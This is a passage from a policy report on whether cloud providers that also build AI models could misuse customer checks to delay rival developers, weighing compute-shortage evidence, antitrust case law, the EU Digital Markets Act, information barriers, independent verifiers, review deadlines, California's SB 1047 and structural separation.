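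A slow check would also be hard to document, because the customer might not know why it was waiting and might not want to accuse a company whose chips it still needed. The contracts in the table are a biased sample, because they come from developers that got their compute. A developer that cloud providers turned away would have no contract to disclose in a prospectus, and may have since gone out of business.

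### Switching when chips and power are short

The sceptics' second point depends on whether someone has chips to spare. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that a rich developer can nearly always find some if it pays enough. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity, according to its amended prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to that purchase, though a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations also contributed. Anthropic can survive such a quarter because it has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, but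 a smaller developer that has to buy at those prices might run out of money.

Contracts for future capacity offer less protection than their size suggests. Anthropic's commitments of all kinds total $895.4 billion, but about $213.8 billion (24%) is subject to termination rights or conditions. A supplier may still need financing, a building or a permit. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027, several months after SpaceX could have left.

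The cloud suppliers with the least certain financing tend to be those with no competing model. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue, and predicted that many of the more than 200 neoclouds would fail or merge. His company competes with them, so the prediction may be partly a sales pitch. If it is right, developers will have fewer neutral places to rent computing power.

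A shortage of power is harder to escape than a shortage of chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips in storage because it lacked buildings with enough electricity to run them. A developer short of chips may be able to order from AMD, but one short of power needs a site with electricity, and new sites take years to build. Political opposition may slow them further. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a pause in approvals of new data centers, and analysts at Deutsche Bank warned that SpaceX's construction there could be delayed. Such delays would benefit companies with sites already running, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

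Microsoft provides some direct evidence of how an integrated provider divides scarce chips. On a call with investors in January 2026, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that the company first met demand for its own products, such as its Copilot assistants, then supplied its research teams, and used what remained for cloud customers. Azure, its cloud business, would have grown faster if it had received all the new chips. So Microsoft was willing to give up some rental income to support its own AI products, which the sceptics' first point suggests is unlikely. But this policy made compute scarcer for every outside customer, from hospitals to AI developers, and did not single out rivals. Most companies would also serve their own products first.

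The sceptics therefore have the better case on the largest developers, at least for now. OpenAI and Anthropic have many suppliers and a lot of money, and some of their suppliers own part of them. Small developers would be in the most danger if a provider refused them compute during a shortage, but the evidence on them is too thin to support either side.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

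The most useful records would be the providers' own files on customer checks. A regulator could use them to see whether developers that compete with the provider waited longer or were refused more often than similar customers that don't, such as drug companies that rent as many chips.

Comparing refusal rates for competing developers and other customers would require many files. Suppose providers refused 12 of 200 competing developers (6%) and four of 200 other customers (2%). If they treated both groups alike, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 25. With 50 companies in each group, the same rates would mean three refusals and one, which would prove almost nothing. No single cloud provider is likely to have 200 competing developers renting at this scale, so a regulator would have to combine records from several providers. It would also have to account for differences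 in ownership, because a start-up with investors in five countries takes longer to check than a drug company listed in New York.

Delivery records would help regulators detect partial foreclosure. If a provider promised chips to a rival and to its own AI team for the same month, the regulator could see who got them on time. This comparison is possible for Microsoft and Anthropic because their contract lets Anthropic cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered, and each cancellation would leave a record. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the capacity it rents from others was running late. It would suggest partial foreclosure if that delay affected Anthropic before it affected Microsoft's Copilot.

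Internal messages, unlike the numbers, could show intent. The FTC can demand these messages with the same power it used in 2024. It could also send new orders to a group of companies that includes SpaceX and some of the smaller developers that the first study left out.

Some evidence may emerge without a regulator's involvement. From January 2027, SpaceX, which also trains Grok, will be able to give Anthropic notice to end their agreements. If SpaceX ends an agreement and rents the chips to someone else at a higher price, it will have acted as any supplier would in a shortage. If it leaves the chips idle, or takes them back for Grok just before Anthropic launches a new model, that will be the first strong example supporting the foreclosure argument, although it won't involve a know-your-customer check.

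## Safeguards against misuse of customer data and unfair refusals

A developer that suspects its cloud provider of stalling could go to court, but competition law in the United States and Europe rarely requires a company to supply a rival. European law does more to protect the developer's data, because a ban on using business customers' data against them will soon apply to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Most other safeguards would need new rules.

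### When the law makes a company supply a rival

In the United States, a company's refusal to supply a rival breaks monopoly law only if the company has monopoly power or is close to getting it. Amazon has less than a third of cloud revenue, well short of what courts normally require. A developer would have to persuade a judge that it depends on a much narrower market, such as clusters of more than 50,000 chips, and that one provider dominates that market.

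It would then have to show that its case resembles *Aspen Skiing*, a dispute over a joint ski pass. After ending the pass, the larger ski company refused to sell the smaller one its lift tickets even at full price, which suggested that it was giving up money to weaken a competitor. A slow customer check is closer to *Trinko*, in which the plaintiff complained that Verizon handled competitors' orders for access to its telephone network worse than its own. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly because Verizon had never offered that access voluntarily and regulators were already supervising it.

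Cloud providers sell compute voluntarily, so a developer that loses an existing contract looks more like the smaller ski company. But the *Aspen* argument is weakest during a shortage, when the developer has the fewest alternatives, because the provider can rent the same chips to someone else and give up almost nothing.

Whether a security law excuses a refusal depends largely on whether the law required the refusal. If export rules forbid renting compute to a customer without a license, a US court won't order the provider to do it. A provider has a weaker defense if the law left the decision to it. In *Phonetele v. AT&T* (1981), AT&T argued that regulatory policy justified its restrictions on other companies' telephone equipment. A federal appeals court held that, for this defense to succeed, AT&T must have had a reasonable basis at the time for believing that the policy made the restrictions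 necessary. A provider with good compliance records could probably meet that test unless its internal messages showed another motive.

European law on refusals also applies only to dominant companies. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice set a strict test: a refusal is abusive only if it has no objective justification, concerns something indispensable and would eliminate all competition from the company that wants access. A developer that could rent from another cloud would fail that test.

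The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) is more helpful. Google had refused to make an app for finding charging stations work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that such a refusal can be abusive even if the platform isn't indispensable, provided that its owner built it for others to use and access would make the app more attractive. The refusal can be abusive even if the refused company kept growing. According to Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025), a finding of abuse doesn't require a precise definition of the affected market. That could help in a case about AI models, whose market changes every few months.

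A dominant company can still refuse access if it would compromise the platform's security. Otherwise it must build the missing connection within a reasonable period, and may charge for doing so. Google first said that only media and messaging apps were compatible, and later cited security and limited resources. If a cloud provider's explanation changed in this way, a judge could examine the change.

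A cloud open to the public resembles Android Auto more than a private delivery network. But it is unclear whether the Android Auto judgment covers scarce capacity, because a chip rented to one developer isn't available to another, while one software template can serve many apps. Dominance is the bigger obstacle. Manganelli (2026) argues in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* that no single cloud provider is legally dominant, and that collective dominance is extremely difficult to prove.

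### Europe's ban on using customers' data

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids this problem by imposing duties on "gatekeepers" that the European Commission designates in advance. The Commission opened investigations of Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure in November 2025 and designated both on December 8, 2026, according to *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. They are the first cloud services designated under the act and have six months to comply.

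Better Regulation's *Obligations for gatekeepers susceptible of being further specified under Article 8* reproduces Article 6(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which prohibits a gatekeeper from using business customers' nonpublic data to compete with them. The ban covers data that customers provide or generate when they use the service, and whatever the gatekeeper can infer from their activity. The act's preamble, published by the Council of the EU, applies the ban to cloud customers' data and to the gatekeeper's whole company, including units that don't compete with the customer.

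This ban goes much further than the need-to-know limit in the 2024 US proposal, because it restricts how a company uses the data as well as who sees it, and it covers ordinary orders and bills. If Amazon learned from a Lisbon developer's order that a new model would be ready in October, and moved up the launch of its own Nova model, that would probably break the ban once it applies. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide annual revenue (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*).

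The ban might not cover the documents handed over by a developer that fails its first customer check, because that developer may never have "used" the service. It would also be hard to prove why Amazon chose a launch date.

Google Cloud and SpaceX are outside the ban. Google is a gatekeeper for other services, but the duty applies only to the services the Commission has listed. Open Markets Institute Europe's *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers* calls for an investigation of Google Cloud too. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft has also objected to Google's omission and that Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court. Amazon may have an arguable case, because neither AWS nor Azure met the act's numerical thresholds. In a brief published before the decision, ICLE argued that the Commission was confusing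 size with being a gateway between businesses and their customers.

The DMA does much less about refusals. Its duty to offer fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. Manganelli thinks the Commission could get a similar result from Article 6(6), which protects users who switch between software services. But that article seems hard to apply when a provider simply won't rent out enough chips. A third Commission investigation is still examining whether the DMA's duties suit the cloud. It covers imbalanced contract terms, according to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act*, so it could lead to stronger rules on access.

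### Information barriers

New safeguards are justified only if the danger is serious. Heim and colleagues expected their oversight scheme to have a limited effect on competition because it would cover only large AI clouds and customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Few companies would be covered, but they would include rival developers.

American electricity regulators have dealt with a similar conflict of interest. Many utilities owned transmission lines and competed with other companies to sell power over them. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) required these utilities to carry competitors' power on the same terms as their own, and to separate the employees who ran the lines from those who sold power in wholesale markets.

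Under the current rules, nobody may pass nonpublic transmission information to a utility's sales staff. If it reaches them anyway, the utility must generally publish it at once so that competitors can see it too. When the information belongs to a customer, the utility publishes only a notice of the leak. A cloud rule would need the same exception, since publishing a developer's training dates would worsen the harm.

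In a cloud company, the barrier would keep customer files from anyone who works on the provider's own models, and auditors would check who had opened each file. This addresses the misuse of information but not delay. The company would also have to pay for more than filing software. Engineers who repair a customer's cluster may also help the provider's model team, so the company would have to hire separate people or accept that some information would leak.

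The barrier is weakest near the top of the company, where someone has to divide scarce chips between customers and the provider's own models. FERC's rules have a similar weakness, because they classify employees by their day-to-day work, so a senior manager may oversee both sides.

In 1999 FERC concluded that utilities still had opportunities to discriminate, and encouraged them to hand control of their lines to independent operators. Such operators now serve about two thirds of US electricity demand. In 2006 a court overturned FERC's extension of its rules to more affiliates of gas pipelines because FERC had no evidence that those affiliates had abused their position. A regulator that wrote similar rules for cloud providers could face the same objection, since nobody has documented a provider misusing a customer check against a rival AI developer.

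### Reports and checks that bypass the provider

If a developer sent its training report straight to the government, as BIS proposed in September 2024, the details would stay out of its cloud provider's compliance files. California's *SB 53*, which became law in 2025, already requires large developers to report safety incidents directly to the state and places no duty on cloud providers.

Reporting directly to the government places little burden on developers, but the government needs secure systems to store the reports and staff who can understand them. The provider could also send the government each large customer's total chip-hours, without saying what they were used for, to help catch developers that understate their plans. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP should take about 140 million hours on H100s at 40% of full speed, so if a developer reported a run of that size but was billed for 300 million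 hours, the government would have reason to ask why.

An independent verifier would examine a customer's owners and stated purpose in the provider's place, then tell the provider only whether it may supply the customer and up to what limit. This would remove much of the provider's power to delay a customer. It would also mean less work for developers, because a developer that uses three clouds could pass one check instead of three.

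The telephone industry offers a precedent. For years AT&T made customers who connected other companies' equipment use special protective devices, arguing that the equipment might harm the network. In the 1970s the Federal Communications Commission replaced this arrangement with technical standards and a registration program, so AT&T no longer judged its competitors' products. A cloud provider that vets rival AI developers has the same conflict of interest, although a customer's ownership is harder to test than a telephone.

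If a check cost $4,500, the top of the range that banks report for a customer review, checking 2,000 large customers a year would cost $9 million. Liability is a greater difficulty, because a provider that remains liable for a prohibited customer will repeat the verifier's work to protect itself, which brings back the delay. To prevent this, the law would have to excuse a provider that relied on the verifier, unless the provider knew something the verifier didn't. The verifier would also hold many developers' secrets, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

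### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

A provider can partially foreclose a rival by delaying its application only if the review has no deadline. A rule could set a compute threshold for the full check and give the provider ten days to send all its questions at once. The provider would then have to decide within 30 days of the application and explain any refusal in writing. An independent reviewer could have another 20 days to hear an appeal, while the provider holds the customer's place in the queue.

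The reviewer would also need a standard, and the DMA's test for security restrictions on operating systems is a useful model. The gatekeeper must show that a measure is necessary and that no less restrictive one would work. Under a similar test, a cloud provider might have to explain why it refused a customer instead of allowing monitored use.

The reviewer's workload looks manageable. In the earlier example of 2,000 large customers, an imperfect check flagged 48, of whom 40 were honest. If all 48 appealed, the reviewer would hear roughly one case a week. But a provider under time pressure may refuse the difficult cases on day 30, so a deadline without an appeal could leave honest developers worse off. Publishing the threshold also lets evaders see how much they can rent without a full check.

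Security officials object, more seriously, that a provider can't wait 30 days to cut off a customer it finds is training a model for a foreign military. Explaining the decision could also do harm, because a customer that learns its provider has traced a hidden owner in Shenzhen can replace that owner with another shell company and apply to a different cloud.

A cloud provider can suspend an account first and have the decision reviewed afterwards. British banks already work under deadlines that allow for secrecy. A bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can report it to the National Crime Agency and hold it. The agency has seven working days to object. If it does, the bank normally has to wait another 31 days, and only a court can extend that period. It can be a crime for the bank to tip off the customer.

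A cloud rule could similarly require a provider to give the customer its reasons for a refusal unless the government agreed within a week that disclosure would endanger an investigation. If the reasons were withheld, an honest customer would struggle to answer evidence it couldn't see, so the reviewer would need access to the full file. The arrangement would fail if officials approved every request for secrecy without reading it. Even so, having to describe a suspicion to the government within days would make it harder for a provider to invent one.

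### Equal treatment and California's SB 1047

Equal-treatment duties go beyond the customer check. Manganelli draws on telecommunications, where a powerful network owner may have to give competitors the same terms it gives itself, or at least comparable ones. Under identical terms, a cloud provider's own AI team would join the same queue for chips and complete the same paperwork as a rival, rather than avoiding both.

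California considered a weaker version in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on the risks of very large AI models, combined a KYC duty with a clause on fair access. It applied to operators of large computing clusters. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* defines these clusters by the same capacity and networking speed as President Biden's executive order.

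SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to record the identity, means of payment and business purpose of any customer that used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. This included American customers, so the bill could have given an integrated provider more information about its domestic rivals than the Commerce Department's proposal that year would have.

The duty changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The April text, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), would have required the operator to assess whether a prospective customer intended to *deploy* a covered model. A later version would have required it to assess whether the customer intended to *train* one. The early versions also created a Frontier Model Division, which could have asked to see the operator's records. The final bill dropped the division and left enforcement to the Attorney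 General.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill also required operators to be able to shut down a customer's training run. The bill gave the customer no procedure for contesting a shutdown.

The fair-access clause was in the bill from the start. It would have required cluster operators to publish a uniform price schedule for access of a given quality and quantity, and barred them from unlawful discrimination or anticompetitive conduct over price or access. Operators could still have offered discounts to universities, public bodies and noncommercial researchers. A parallel clause covered developers that sold access to their models.

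Lawmakers probably removed both clauses in the amendments of August 19, 2024. In July, Anthropic had asked for the pricing rules and the KYC duty to be dropped as outside the bill's proper scope, but the KYC duty stayed. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credits the company with influencing the August changes. Anthropic's request is the likely reason for the removal, but this is unconfirmed because Wiener's public explanation concentrated on other amendments, such as the end of the Frontier Model Division. Two years later, Anthropic rents most of its compute from companies that compete with it.

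The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day, according to Plural Policy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. The bill's cloud duties don't seem to have been the deciding factor in the veto.

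The lost clause would have given a delayed developer only modest help. A public price list would have exposed an inflated quote, but the ban on *unlawful* discrimination mostly repeated existing law. The clause also set no deadline for customer checks and didn't cover the provider's own AI team. Uniform prices would have been awkward for individually negotiated ten-year contracts, and a price list doesn't determine who gets chips in a shortage.

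### Separating clouds from AI developers

The most drastic safeguard would be to make Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their cloud businesses, as Ramzanali recommends. This would address the misuse of information, the pretext for refusal and the unequal costs.

Separating cloud companies from AI developers would also be slow and expensive. The US government sued AT&T in 1974, and the breakup took effect ten years later. Google designs its chips and models together, which might be harder to do well if its cloud were a separate company. Without Google's advertising profits, a separate cloud might also build fewer data centers, which would make compute scarcer for everyone. Separation could fail if the new cloud companies then bought large stakes in AI developers, so the law would have to limit those stakes too.

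One compromise, borrowed from electricity, would let providers keep their data centers but have an independent operator allocate the chips. No one appears to have tried this in the cloud. The operator would have to handle different kinds of chips, private contracts and jobs that run for months, so allocating chips would probably be harder than running a power grid.

### A held order under each safeguard

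In the earlier example, Granite Cloud held Tejo Modelos's order for 110,000 chips from September 1 to November 1 because a new shareholder, a Luxembourg fund, wouldn't name its own investors. Suppose Tejo reported the new owner on July 10 and the fund has nothing to hide. The table shows what each safeguard would probably change if it were the only one in force.

| Safeguard | Could Granite's model team learn the training dates? | When could Tejo start? |
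|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | November 1 |
| Information barrier | Only through a leak or a senior executive | November 1 |
| Direct report to the government | It could estimate them from the order | November 1 |
| Independent verifier | Yes | About September 1 |
| Deadlines and appeal | Yes | About September 1, if Granite approves or Tejo wins its appeal |
| Equal treatment | Yes | Possibly earlier than November 1 |
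| Structural separation | Granite would have no model team | Probably soon after September 1 |

The verifier addresses the cause of the delay. The fund may not want to show its investor list to a company that competes with Tejo, but it could show the list to a neutral party that tells Granite only that the owners are acceptable.

Under the deadlines, Granite would have to ask for translations and proof of the fund's money by July 20 and decide by August 9. If Granite refused, an appeal would end around August 29. If Tejo lost, it would at least know it needed another cloud provider, but it couldn't easily find 110,000 chips in three days.

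An equal-treatment rule could stop Granite from giving Tejo's chips to its own model team while the review continued. At $5 an hour each, the chips would earn $13.2 million a day, so leaving them idle until November would cost Granite about $805 million. But Granite could still rent them to other customers for a few weeks at a time, so the rule would weaken but not remove its motive for delay.

Together, an information barrier, a verifier and a deadline would protect Tejo's plans and start date, and would cost far less than a breakup.

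Structural separation would also create a different bias. A separate Granite would lose up to $13.2 million for each day of review and gain nothing from a delay to Tejo's model, so it might approve the fund too quickly. Megaspeed had no competing model, yet it recorded agreements worth billions of dollars with an Alibaba subsidiary, so a provider without a conflict of interest still needs someone to check its work.
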